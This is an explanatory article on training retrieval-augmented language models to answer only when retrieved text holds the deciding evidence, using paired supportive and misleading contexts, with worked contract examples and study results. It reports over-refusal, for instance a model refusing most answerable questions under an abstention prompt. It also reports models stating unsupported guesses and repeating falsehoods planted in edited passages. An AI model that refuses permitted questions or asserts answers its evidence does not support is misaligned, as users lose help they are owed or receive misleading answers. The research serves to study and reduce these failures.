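# Training retrieval-augmented models on supportive and misleading contexts

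## Answering from retrieved text when the evidence may be missing

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever picks passages from a collection of documents, and a language model called the generator answers a question with those passages in its input. These passages are called the context, and a language model that works this way is called a retrieval-augmented model.

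Retrieval is most useful when the answer exists only in an organisation's own files, such as the tolerance in a specification or a 2019 amendment to one supplier's contract. A model cannot have learned such facts from its training text, so without the right document it can only guess. Retrieval-augmented models tend to answer even when the retrieved documents lack the necessary evidence. One remedy is to train the model on two versions of the context for each question, one with the evidence needed to answer it and one without, so that it learns to answer only when the evidence is present.

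Part of the difficulty starts with the retriever, which typically scores each passage on the words it shares with the question and on closeness of meaning, then passes on the few that score highest. Neither score measures whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tests for this gap by matching a question and a sufficient set of passages with an insufficient counterpart. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, had already used the same idea to separate errors where the model failed to use a sufficient context from errors where the context was insufficient. They found that models often answered even when the context was insufficient.

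### Three sources of an answer

A correct answer does not show that the model used the retrieved documents. In *Bounding Hallucinations*, a post for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, Parcalabescu distinguishes three ways a model can arrive at a correct answer. It may have taken the answer from the retrieved text, recalled it from training, or relied on a cue that correlates with the answer, such as the phrasing of the question or a name that appears in only one of the passages.

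An accuracy score does not distinguish right answers drawn from the evidence from those drawn from memory or from cues in the text. This matters because a model may well have memorised parts of a public benchmark during training, but it cannot have memorised the documents that users bring. Parcalabescu argues that asking for a citation does not fix this, because the model picks its quotation after it has settled on an answer, so the quotation can be genuine even when the answer came from somewhere else. A tester can gauge memory by asking the question with no context, which gives the model's closed-book answer. Cues are harder to isolate because they are in the same text as the evidence.

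### A contract with one clause missing

Parcalabescu's invented example shows how a cue can be mistaken for evidence. A buyer receives a defective delivery and notifies the supplier by signed letter 15 working days after finding the defect. The model has to say whether the buyer gave notice in time. The contract contains a clause requiring notice within ten working days of discovering a defect, so the answer is no.

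Suppose the retriever misses that clause and instead returns one from the same contract that requires notice of a defect to be in writing. This clause is on the same subject as the question, and the signed letter satisfies it. The model therefore wrongly answers that the notice is in time, without indicating that the answer is a guess.

The model cannot detect that a clause is missing, but it can still conclude that the retrieved text leaves open whether the notice was in time. Answering that question requires comparing the 15 days with a deadline, and the text sets no deadline.

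In the example, the ten-day clause is the deciding evidence, because the context does not settle the question without it. A supportive context contains the deciding evidence, whether or not it also contains other clauses. A misleading context seems relevant but lacks the deciding evidence, as when it contains only the written-form clause. That clause is also a distractor, a passage that resembles the subject of the question but does not answer it (researchers who train retrievers call this a hard negative). A context pair is a supportive and a misleading context for the same question.

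When the context is misleading, the model should abstain by saying that the context does not settle the question. Any other reply is an unsupported answer, even if it is correct. For example, the model might have replied that the notice was late because many contracts set short deadlines. It would have been right about the contract, but nothing in the text would have supported the reply. The opposite mistake is over-refusal, where the model abstains even though the context contains the ten-day clause.

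A contradicting context differs from one with missing evidence because it contains an answer, but the wrong one. Suppose the retriever returns the deadline clause from a corrupted copy of the contract, in which "ten" has become "twenty". A careful reader with no other source would read the clause correctly and conclude that the notice is in time. Checking whether the context includes the deadline would not reveal the error, since the deadline is there. To catch it, the reader needs a second copy of the contract or some other outside information. Researchers often call this kind of context "misleading", which makes some of their results easy to misread.

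### Asking the model to abstain

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. Developers who optimise models for such benchmarks may therefore be training them to guess.

The simplest countermeasure is a prompt instruction to abstain when the context is insufficient. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested such instructions in a controlled study of three small models, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using them as released, without further training. The study drew 500 questions from each of two datasets: Natural Questions, which mostly contains questions about single facts, and HotpotQA, whose questions require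 combining facts from two passages. Each question came with five passages, and Setiawan varied what those passages contained.

| Setiawan's name for the condition | The five passages | Kind of context, as defined above | Answer rate with an instruction to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Only passages that the dataset marks as evidence | Supportive | 79.3% |
| Degraded | Three evidence passages, two distractors | Supportive | 79.0% |
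| Missing | Five distractors | Misleading | At most 1.0% for any model and dataset |
| Misleading | One evidence passage edited to state a wrong answer, four distractors | Contradicting | 41.6% |

The first, second and last rates are averages over the three models and two datasets. The last two rows cover the same 532 questions, the ones where Setiawan's program could swap the correct answer for a wrong one of the same type. For instance, in a passage about who sang a song, it replaced "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" and left the rest unchanged.

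So the study's "missing" condition is a misleading context in the sense defined above, and its "misleading" condition is a contradicting one. By these definitions, the instruction to abstain if the context did not contain enough information worked on misleading contexts, since the models almost never answered when given only distractors. But they hardly needed the instruction, because under the baseline prompt Llama and Qwen already answered less than 4 percent of these questions, and only Phi, on Natural Questions, reached 26.7 percent. The baseline prompt also contained a hint, however, because its required output format listed "abstain" as one of two permitted decisions.

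The instruction failed on contradicting contexts. It lowered the answer rate only from 58.2 percent to 41.6 percent, with a range from 13.6 percent for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3 percent for Llama on Natural Questions. In 63 percent of those answers the model repeated the planted falsehood, and in 3 percent it gave the true answer. Asking the model to reason about sufficiency before deciding lowered the average only to 37.8 percent. This would be expected from an instruction about sufficiency, since the edited passage contains enough information to answer, even though that information is false.

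Setiawan also tried having the model answer each question a second time with no passages. The system abstained if a confident closed-book answer disagreed with the answer from the context. This cut the answer rate on contradicting contexts to 13.3 percent, but it also discarded 49.8 percent of the answers that the same model had got right from good evidence. The closed-book answers were an unreliable check, since only 12.0 percent of them were correct on the questions with edited passages.

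The main result is therefore not a reason for training on supportive and misleading contexts. Such training teaches a model to check whether the evidence is present, and a false document passes that check. Parcalabescu acknowledges that her group's method will treat misinformation in the context as proof.

Even where the instruction worked, it lowered the answer rate from 91.7 to 79.3 percent when all five slots held good evidence. Across models and datasets, 378 answers turned into abstentions, and 173 of those answers had been correct.

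Instructions also helped in a smaller test. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote 30 cases in which a short reference text covered some or all parts of a three-part question, and gave them to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. When the text was only labelled as reference material, the models made unsupported claims on 71 and 90 percent of the parts it did not cover. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material and say where it ran out cut the rates to 0 and 6 percent, even though many of the cases contained a trap like the written-form clause, a tempting conclusion that the text seemed to support.

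The errors that remained after the instruction were subtler. The models tended to overstate the text, for example by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. A second, stronger judge model found many more of these overstatements than the first had. Mohammadi calls the study a pilot and notes that it can't distinguish between strong models because Claude Haiku's results were already near perfect.

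### Where instructions fall short

If a sentence in the prompt can reduce guessing this much, the fact that uninstructed models guess is not enough to justify training. Training has to be justified by cases where the remaining text comes closer to answering the question than distractors usually do.

In *Bounding Hallucinations*, the paper behind Parcalabescu's post, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2026) gave three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters a prompt that asked them to reject a question if the context did not support an answer. They then hid the parts of each context whose removal did most to push the model towards a wrong answer. On the HotpotQA questions they had answered correctly with the full context, the models avoided a wrong answer in only 35, 51 and 39 percent of cases before any further training.

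Setiawan's instructed models abstained on nearly every set of distractors from this same dataset. The two studies used different models and output formats, so the gap has more than one possible cause. Judging from the set-ups, the most likely is the difference in what was removed. Setiawan removed every evidence passage, while Deiseroth and colleagues removed parts of the context chosen adversarially against the model under test, which may still leave a HotpotQA question with half of its evidence. Their method is closer to the example of the contract missing one clause, though it is also a worst case that an ordinary retrieval error may not match. The weakness also varied by dataset. The same instructed models avoided a wrong answer in 83 to 92 percent of cases on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, and in 62 to 95 percent on the trivia dataset TriviaQA.

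Larger models have trouble too, at least on demanding tests. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that models could answer and altered the question or its context to introduce one of six defects, such as missing information, ambiguity or a false premise. They prompted more than 30 models either to answer or to return a code for the defect. In cases that called for refusal, the best model on single-document contexts chose the right code 73.0 percent of the time, and the best on multi-document contexts did so 47.4 percent of the time. These figures understate how often the models declined to answer, because a refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure. Only one of the six defects corresponds to a misleading context.

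On the single-document test, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3 percent of the cases that called for refusal, but it also refused more than 60 percent of the questions it could have answered. Judged only by its missed refusals, it would have looked successful. A prompt can make a model cautious in general without making it better at telling sufficient context from insufficient context.

Parcalabescu reports a test of newer models using the real approval file for a hydrogen pipeline in Germany. Each of 100 items asks whether the project meets one legal condition, and for 22 of them the file does not contain the answer. Four frontier models were told to reply "Reject" if the information was insufficient. Three of them did so on 16 of the 22 unanswerable items, and Claude Opus 5 did so on 6.

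One item asks whether the project qualifies for an exemption from nature-protection rules. The file never establishes the grounds for an exemption, but it quotes a general finding that hydrogen pipelines serve an overriding public interest. Three of the four models said the condition for an exemption was met. Much as with the written-form clause, the text covers the right subject but lacks the deciding fact. The test is still weak evidence, because it covers a single project, each model answered each item once, and the company that ran it was promoting its own training method.

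*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may recognise that a question lacks necessary information and still give a definite answer. The experiments used under-specified questions, so they apply to retrieved contexts only by analogy, but they suggest that a model needs practice both in noticing that information is missing and in responding accordingly.

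### The three roles in Merlin-Arthur training

Deiseroth and colleagues' remedy, Merlin-Arthur training, has three roles. Arthur is the language model being trained, which users would eventually query. Given a question and a context, it can either answer or respond that the context does not settle the question. Merlin, the helper, prepares a supportive context, and Morgana, the adversary, prepares a misleading one. Merlin and Morgana are procedures that select text according to how Arthur currently responds to it, rather than additional models that need their own training.

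The names come from interactive proof systems, which complexity theorists have studied since the mid-1980s. In these systems, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true, and the system is useless if a dishonest prover can convince the verifier of a false claim. Wäldchen and colleagues applied these roles to image classifiers in 2024, and Deiseroth and colleagues later applied them to retrieved text.

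In the supplier case, Merlin keeps the ten-day clause and hides clauses around it. Morgana hides the ten-day clause and keeps the written-form clause. Arthur should answer "no" to Merlin's file and abstain on Morgana's, without being told who prepared either one.

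## Why a model must see both contexts to learn to check

Merlin-Arthur training prepares two contexts for every question because training on either one alone would reward a model that never checks for evidence. Suppose the model earns one point for the right response to each context. The table shows how three policies would score in the supplier case, assuming the model correctly reads the clauses it receives.

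| Policy | Supportive context (includes the ten-day clause) | Misleading context (only the written-form clause) | Points per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | Correct answer: 1 | Unsupported answer: 0 | 1 |
| Always abstain | Over-refusal: 0 | Correct abstention: 1 | 1 |
| Check for the deciding evidence first | Correct answer: 1 | Correct abstention: 1 | 2 |

When training uses only supportive contexts, a model that always answers scores as well as one that checks the context. Ordinary fine-tuning for question answering works this way, since every training question comes with an answer to reproduce. If all the contexts are misleading, a model can score just as well by refusing everything. Checking earns a higher score than always answering or always refusing only when training includes both kinds of context. Parcalabescu gives the same reason for Arthur's two contexts.

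A model trained only on supportive contexts scores the same whether it checks the context or answers without checking. It could still end up checking, but since training doesn't reward the extra step, whether it does depends on what it learned in earlier training.

Results from mathematics training suggest that rewarding only answers does discourage abstention, but unevenly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and never called for abstention. They then tested it on AbstentionBench, which includes questions a model should decline. When the model was instructed to abstain where appropriate, the share of those questions it declined fell from 59.5 percent before the training to 49.9 percent after. Without the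 instruction, the share rose from 38.7 to 45.2 percent. So the training weakened the effect of the instruction without making the model guess more in general.

### A floor on the loss

Each policy in the table is all or nothing, but a language model assigns probabilities to possible replies, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss. We can make the argument more precise by using this loss.

Let p be the probability that the model answers rather than abstains. The loss for this choice, in bits, is −log₂ p on a supportive context and −log₂(1 − p) on a misleading one. The loss is 0 if the model makes the right choice with probability 1, and 1 if it makes the right choice with probability 1/2.

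Now suppose that the model bases its choice only on features that both contexts of a pair share. In the supplier case these would include the wording of the question, the style of the contract and, if the supportive context also keeps it, the written-form clause. Since these features are the same in both contexts, p must be the same too. The average loss over the pair is then

−½ log₂ p − ½ log₂(1 − p),

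which is lowest at p = ½, where it equals exactly 1 bit. However cleverly the model combines the shared features, and however many pairs it trains on, they leave it no better than a coin toss at deciding whether to answer.

A model that ignores the evidence can reach a slightly lower loss when one context is weighted more heavily than with equal weights. If the supportive context has twice the weight of the misleading one, such a model does best by answering with probability ⅔, which gives a loss of 0.92 bits. To get a lower loss, the model must use a difference between the two contexts, and in a well-made pair that difference is the deciding evidence.

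Unpaired data have no such floor. Imagine a dataset in which half the questions come with sufficient contexts and the other half, which are different questions, come with insufficient ones. Suppose that high word overlap between question and context indicates a sufficient context 90 percent of the time, and low overlap an insufficient one equally often. A model that looks only at overlap can answer with probability 0.9 when it is high and 0.1 when it is low. Its loss is

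−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The model has removed more than half of the loss without looking for evidence. Reading the context would still reduce the remaining 0.47 bits, so unpaired data can teach a model to check. But the training signal for checking comes from the one example in ten where the cue fails. In the supplier case, the written-form clause shares the words "notice" and "defect" with the question, so a model that relied on overlap would probably answer.

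*Competency Problems* (2021) proposes a similar ideal for language data in general. It assumes that in a task requiring real understanding, no single feature, such as one word, should carry information about the correct label, so any correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. Context pairs meet this condition for every feature that both contexts share.

The argument has two gaps. First, cutting a clause also shortens the text and lowers its overlap with the question, so with carelessly built pairs, the model can rely on these cues instead of the evidence. Second, the floor applies only to the choice between answering and abstaining, so a model could detect that the evidence is present and still answer from memory.

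### Grass instead of cows

Parcalabescu illustrates the problem with an image classifier. In its training photos, every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, so the grass predicts the label "cow" as well as the animal does. Grass is easier to detect, so the classifier learns to detect the grass instead of the cow. It scores well on similar photos, but it labels a cow on a beach as a camel and an empty meadow as a cow. More photos of the same kind would not help, because each animal would still appear on its usual background. In a well-known real case, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow behind the animal.

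Cropping the photos separates the cow from the grass. Arthur should answer "cow" when he sees the full photo but abstain when he sees Morgana's crop, which shows only the grass. Because the grass appears in both, he can no longer use it to decide whether to answer. He should also answer "cow" when he sees Merlin's crop, which shows only the cow, so he learns that he doesn't need the grass.

In Parcalabescu's illustration, Arthur first learns to distrust Morgana's crops. Because he cannot tell who made a crop, he begins to abstain on Merlin's as well and loses points. He can recover those points without falling for Morgana's crops again only by looking for the animal.

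In retrieved text, the grass corresponds to a passage that regularly appears with the answer but doesn't contain it. If every contract in an archive puts the written-form clause next to the deadline, a model that has only seen the two together can treat either one as a sign that it should answer. Showing the model the same contract once with the deadline and once without it would correct this, whereas adding more contracts from that archive would not.

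### A direct test

Li, Guo and colleagues tested the argument directly in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (September 2026). They trained the same model with and without each kind of context and compared the results.

For each question, they built three matched variants: supporting documents only, supporting documents plus distractors, and distractors only. In their example, a notice that names a new room supports an answer, but one that only confirms the move does not. The target reply is the correct answer when the supporting documents are present, and "Insufficient information." when there are only distractors.

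The support-only and distractor-only variants share no documents, so a model trained on only those two could learn to abstain whenever it saw a distractor. The mixed variant is included because it contains the same distractors but requires an answer. The argument about shared features therefore applies to the mixed and distractor-only variants as a pair. The mixed variant's loss counts twice as much as the distractor-only variant's, so a model that looked only at the distractors could not get below 0.92 bits on that pair.

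Li and colleagues also prove a formal version of the tie between policies. A loss computed only on supportive contexts has no term for contexts without support, so two models that behave identically on supportive contexts receive the same loss even if they behave differently on the others. Adding an abstention term to the loss removes the tie. They also show that each context on which the model ranks the correct answer and the abstention in the wrong order adds at least one bit to the loss before weighting, so a sufficiently low loss guarantees the right order on the training contexts.

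The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and 2,147 sets of training contexts. The test covered 863 other questions. Most came from 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, three multi-hop datasets whose questions require facts from several documents. The rest came from TriviaQA. The contexts without support came from BM25, a search method that ranks documents largely by the words they share with the question.

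| Training | Correct on supportive contexts, average of four datasets | Unsupported answers, three multi-hop datasets | Unsupported answers, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 100% | 100% |
| None, with an instruction to abstain | 30.1% | 7.1–17.3% | 99.6% |
| Divide-then-Align, a rival method | 33.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Supportive contexts only | 66.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading contexts only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
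| Both, but with documents from unrelated questions in place of distractors | 65.6% | 50.0–58.9% | 99.2% |
| Both, matched (Regime Boundary Alignment) | 66.1% | 0% | 0% |

As the payoff table predicts, the model always answered when trained only on supportive contexts and always abstained when trained only on misleading ones. Training on both removed the unsupported answers and gave about the same accuracy as training on supportive contexts alone. In a question-by-question comparison, accuracy was 0.58 percentage points lower with both, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 1.84 points to a gain of 0.67.

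Divide-then-Align trains a model on preferences between replies. It sorts questions by whether the model knows the answer and whether the documents supply it, and teaches the model to abstain when neither is true. In this test, the trained model still answered every question that lacked support.

The run with unrelated documents tests the value of pairing. The model was trained to abstain just as often, but on text about a different subject, so it could use the subject alone to decide when to abstain. When it was later given distractors on the right subject, it answered at least half of the multi-hop questions and nearly all of the TriviaQA ones instead of abstaining. The instruction to abstain also failed on TriviaQA. Li and colleagues suggest that a model is most likely to have memorised the answers to simple factual questions like those in TriviaQA.

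The figures for the untrained model are less reliable. Its accuracy of 2.9 percent probably reflects the scoring, which required an exact match with the reference answer and would have marked a correct answer wrong if it came in a full sentence. The scoring also used fixed word patterns to detect abstentions, so it may have counted refusals worded differently as answers. By this measure, the untrained model already answered every unsupported question, so the study shows that training on supportive contexts doesn't stop a model from guessing, but it can't show that such training causes guessing.

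The main result also held for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In both, unsupported answers fell from 100 to 0 percent and accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points. The paper's abstract instead reports a drop of more than 60 points on the three multi-hop datasets, so it may refer to another version of the experiment.

A score of 0 percent could also mean that the model had learned to recognise BM25's failures. Li and colleagues therefore tested it on misses from a retriever that ranks documents by meaning, and the rate of unsupported answers rose only to 0.1 percent. But when they kept only one of the supporting documents for a multi-hop question, the model answered 83.1 percent of the time. On artificial test cases where the context was insufficient in other ways, including through negation, it answered between 76.5 and 99.3 percent of the time.

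The case with one document left most resembles a contract that lacks its deadline clause. The model seems to have learned to abstain when all the support is missing, the only kind of gap in its training.

### Edited pairs in earlier work

Researchers had run into the same difficulty with classifiers. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, changing only what was necessary. Counterfactually augmented data are training sets that contain both the originals and such edited copies.

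A simple linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews labelled 80 percent of new original reviews correctly, but only 51 percent of revised ones, about chance. It had treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. The workers had left such words alone, so each word appeared in both versions of a review and no longer predicted the label. After training on originals and revisions together, the classifier labelled 84 percent of original reviews and 87 percent of revised ones correctly.

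Their other task tests the argument about shared features almost directly. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A model that sees only the hypothesis should score around 35 percent, by always guessing the most common label. Yet one trained on SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, reached 69 percent, because the hypotheses contained clues to their labels.

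Kaushik and colleagues had workers rewrite the premises so that the same hypothesis appeared with all three labels, and they also collected rewritten hypotheses. The hypothesis-only model's accuracy fell to 44 percent when it was trained on a mixture of original and revised examples, and to chance when it was trained on revised examples alone. Part of the drop to 44 percent came from using less data, since a model trained on equally few original examples scored 60 percent. The drop from 60 to 44 percent is therefore a better measure of the effect of the revisions.

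The editing left traces that let BERT, a small language model from 2018, distinguish revised reviews from originals 77 percent of the time. These traces did not reveal the label, because the workers had edited reviews in both directions. But if a developer edits only the misleading context of each pair, the same kind of trace would reveal when the model should abstain.

*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) applied the method to missing evidence, using variants much like those in Regime Boundary Alignment. The training data contained each claim with its original evidence, plus two altered copies. One copy had a distractor sentence added and kept the original label. The other had information removed and was usually labeled "not enough info".

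*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses edited examples for testing instead. Experts build each contrast set by making small edits to a single test example, and most of these edits change the correct answer. Under the paper's consistency measure, a model passes a set only if it gets every version right.

Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited examples than on the originals. On DROP, which asks for arithmetic and comparisons over a passage, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and the model passed only 39 percent of the sets. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, accuracy fell from 86.1 to 71.1 percent, and the model passed 59 percent of the sets. Added difficulty does not fully explain these drops, because when the researchers tested one another on four of the datasets, their own scores fell by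 between 0.4 and 6.8 points.

Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", meaning that they can prove a model has missed something but not that it has learned the task. They also kept such sets out of the training data, because training on pairs of the same design as the test pairs could teach a model simple rules that work only for that design. Regime Boundary Alignment got its perfect score on test contexts of the same design as its training contexts, and the score collapsed when the design changed.

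### Edits teach only what they change

By the same argument, every feature that both versions share loses its value, including useful ones that the editors happened to leave alone. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example in which two children are eating a pizza. If an editor makes the hypothesis "the two children are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking", a model can learn to compare only the verbs. It may then miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

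Joshi and He analyze this for a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1. Its robust features always correlate with the label, while the correlation between its spurious features and the label can break after training. Trained on unedited data, the classifier gives weight to both. An ideal edit changes all the robust features to values typical of the opposite label and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. The spurious features then no longer correlate with the label, and their weight falls to zero.

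However, if the edit changes only some of the robust features, the others also stop correlating with the label. The classifier then can't distinguish them from the spurious features, so their weights also fall to zero.

Whether this does more harm than good depends on how much of the useful signal the edits cover. Joshi and He measure the strength of a group of features by the squared length of its mean vector, and they set the strength of both the robust and the spurious features to 1. Training on the edited data then gives a larger error than training on the original data if the edited features make up less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77, of the robust strength. The exact threshold is specific to this simplified model, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it.

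They found the same problem in real data in experiments with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They sorted the edits to SNLI by type and trained on one type at a time. A model trained on edits that insert words scored 79.3 percent on new edits of that type but only 55.0 percent on edits that change a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples scored 69.3 percent on the negation edits.

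Results were better on BoolQ, which is closer to answering from retrieved text. Training on edits that replace individual words improved accuracy on all four other types of edit tested, for example from 61.0 to 70.8 percent on edits that change a quantity. Training on negation edits improved accuracy on some types and lowered it by two to three points on others. The damage therefore depends on how closely the training edits resemble the cases the model is given later.

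With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, adding more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI, a separate inference dataset. Adding more edited data without controlling the types of edit helped less. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data worked better than the same amount of edited data.

The editing also strengthened an existing shortcut. A negation word in an SNLI hypothesis often signals a contradiction, and it did so even more often in the edited data. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7 percent after training on the edited data, compared with 63.3 percent after ordinary training.

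In context pairs, the misleading contexts should vary in what they leave out. The model gave unsupported answers on partial evidence 83.1 percent of the time, as Joshi and He's analysis would predict, because every misleading context in its training contained no support at all. A training set that sometimes removed only one of two documents, or a single sentence, would at least cover the missing-clause case. Morgana already hides individual sentences.

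Other work on edited data has given mixed results. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited examples improved results on other datasets, but no more than a similar amount of ordinary data did, and that they could make models less robust on difficult examples. Teney et al. (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, had better results with a training objective that uses the difference between the original and edited versions of an example to steer what the model responds to, instead of treating them as separate examples. This improved performance on data unlike the training set.

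Larger edits can also help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) replaced minimal edits with looser, machine-generated rewrites of film reviews. Sentiment classifiers trained on these rewrites did better on most outside datasets than classifiers trained on the crowd workers' revisions, but worse on tests that people had edited by hand. Looser rewriting is riskier for context pairs, because the model could use any additional difference between the two contexts in place of the evidence.

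Results with newer language models are still mixed. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) used them to generate edited training examples in several languages. On SIB200, a topic-classification dataset, the edited examples generally made classifiers more robust. On XNLI, a multilingual inference dataset, they consistently reduced robustness in English. Using edited examples in several languages at once improved robustness in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

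## Finding the sentences that decide the answer

To build a context pair, a developer first has to find the sentences that decide the answer. People can mark them by hand, a program can search the text for the answer, or a second language model can judge which sentences matter. A program can also hide one sentence at a time and measure how much the model's probability of answering correctly drops.

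Annotators, string searches and judging models all look for sentences that would settle the question for a careful reader. Hiding sentences from the model shows which ones it relies on. These are often the same sentences, but many of the errors described below occur when they differ.

### Annotation, string matching and judging models

Some public datasets mark the evidence for an answer. SQuAD 2.0 marks the span of the passage that contains the answer, and HotpotQA marks supporting facts, the sentences a reader needs to reach the answer. Supporting facts are closer to deciding evidence, because a span only shows where the words of the answer are. For example, the passage "The two kings signed the treaty in 1648. It ended the war" answers the question of when the war ended. The answer span is "1648", but the passage would not settle the question without the second sentence.

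Annotators may also mark a fact in one place when the context states it in two. Deleting the marked sentence would then leave the answer in a context that is supposed to lack it. The main drawback is the labour of annotating. As Parcalabescu points out, academic benchmarks come with annotations but a company's document archive does not.

String matching takes almost no compute. TriviaQA has no marked evidence, so in the Merlin-Arthur paper Parcalabescu and her co-authors hid part of a context and searched the rest for the reference answer to estimate whether the evidence was still there. This method can wrongly count a passage that mentions Paris for an unrelated reason as evidence for any question whose answer is Paris, and it misses the answer "ten" in a passage that gives the figure as "10". String matching works best for names and dates. It fails when the reader has to infer the answer,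 as in the supplier case, where the answer is "no" but the ten-day clause doesn't contain that word.

A judging model can handle paraphrase and inference, but it requires at least one model call per context. Joren and colleagues used a model this way to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient. The judge may make the same mistake that the training is supposed to correct. For example, a model that accepted the public-interest remark in the hydrogen pipeline test would probably have marked that remark as deciding evidence. A judge that can answer the question without the context may also fail to detect that the text is missing a step.

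### How AtMan hides a sentence

AtMan, short for attention manipulation, measures how much each part of an input affects a model's output. *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to explain the outputs of language models and image-text models. Merlin-Arthur training uses the method to choose which sentences to hide.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer of the model, every token takes in information from the tokens before it through attention. The model gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, so a token with a low score contributes little. AtMan lowers the scores of the tokens in one sentence without changing the words or their positions, so it leaves no gap or placeholder in the text.

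Suppose three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0, which give them weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The original version of AtMan multiplies the score of a suppressed token by 0.1, which cuts the first token's weight to 0.27. The AtMan paper by Deiseroth and colleagues reports that this partial suppression worked better than masking a token completely. Merlin-Arthur training masks the token completely by setting its score to minus infinity, so its weight becomes exactly 0 and the other two tokens share all the attention. Multiplying a negative score by 0.1 moves it towards zero and so raises the token's weight, a problem that complete masking avoids.

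The suppression applies to every layer. If it applied only to the last one, information about the deadline could already have reached later tokens in an earlier layer, and the model could still use it.

The full procedure for a context made up of sentences is as follows:

1. Suppress attention to all the tokens of one sentence and leave the rest of the context as it is.
2. Run the model on the question and record the probability it gives to the correct answer and to abstention.
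3. Restore the sentence and do the same with the next one, until every sentence has had its turn.
4. Rank the sentences by the recorded probabilities.

The AtMan paper illustrates this with the text "Ben likes to eat burgers and", which the model should continue with "fries". Before any suppression, the loss on "fries" is 1.72. When the words are suppressed one at a time, "burgers" gets the highest score, 14.2, so the prediction depends most on that word.

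The procedure needs a reference answer for each question, because it monitors that answer's probability, but nobody has to mark the documents. It takes one pass through the model per sentence. Parcalabescu notes that testing every possible selection of sentences from a forty-sentence document would take over a trillion passes. Testing only the selections that hide exactly 24 sentences would still take about 63 billion passes, whereas AtMan needs 40.

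Gradient-based methods also measure influence, by tracing the output back through the model to estimate how a tiny change in each token would affect it. According to Deiseroth and colleagues, this takes almost twice the memory of an ordinary pass. Parcalabescu and her co-authors raise the more basic objection that sensitivity to a tiny change does not show what would happen if a sentence were removed. Reading the attention weights would use fewer computing resources, but a token can receive a lot of attention without supporting the particular answer.

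### A five-sentence contract file

Merlin and Morgana each compute a score for every sentence from the recorded probabilities. For sentence i, the scores are

Merlin: p(correct answer, with i hidden)

Morgana: 1 − p(correct answer, with i hidden) − p(abstention, with i hidden).

Merlin's score for a sentence is high when the model does well without that sentence. Morgana's score is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer without it. Any reply that is neither correct nor an abstention counts as wrong. Each then hides the sentences with the highest scores. The share to hide is adjustable, and Parcalabescu and her co-authors used 60 percent during training.

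The table applies this to an invented file for the supplier case. The question is still whether a notice sent 15 working days after the buyer found the defect was in time.

| Sentence hidden | Correct answer (Merlin's score) | Abstention | Wrong answer (Morgana's score) | Merlin | Morgana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties: "This agreement is between the buyer and the supplier." | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | Hides | Hides |
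| Deadline: "The buyer must report a defect within ten working days of finding it." | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | Keeps | Hides |
| Written form: "Reports of defects must be in writing." | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Hides | Keeps |
| Definition: "Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays are not working days." | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.17 | Keeps | Hides |
| Governing law: "German law applies to this agreement." | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.10 | Hides | Keeps |

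Merlin hides the sentences on written form (score 0.84), governing law (0.83) and the parties (0.80). His file still has the deadline and the definition of a working day. Morgana hides the deadline (0.75), the definition (0.17) and the parties (0.12). Her file still has the sentences on written form and governing law.

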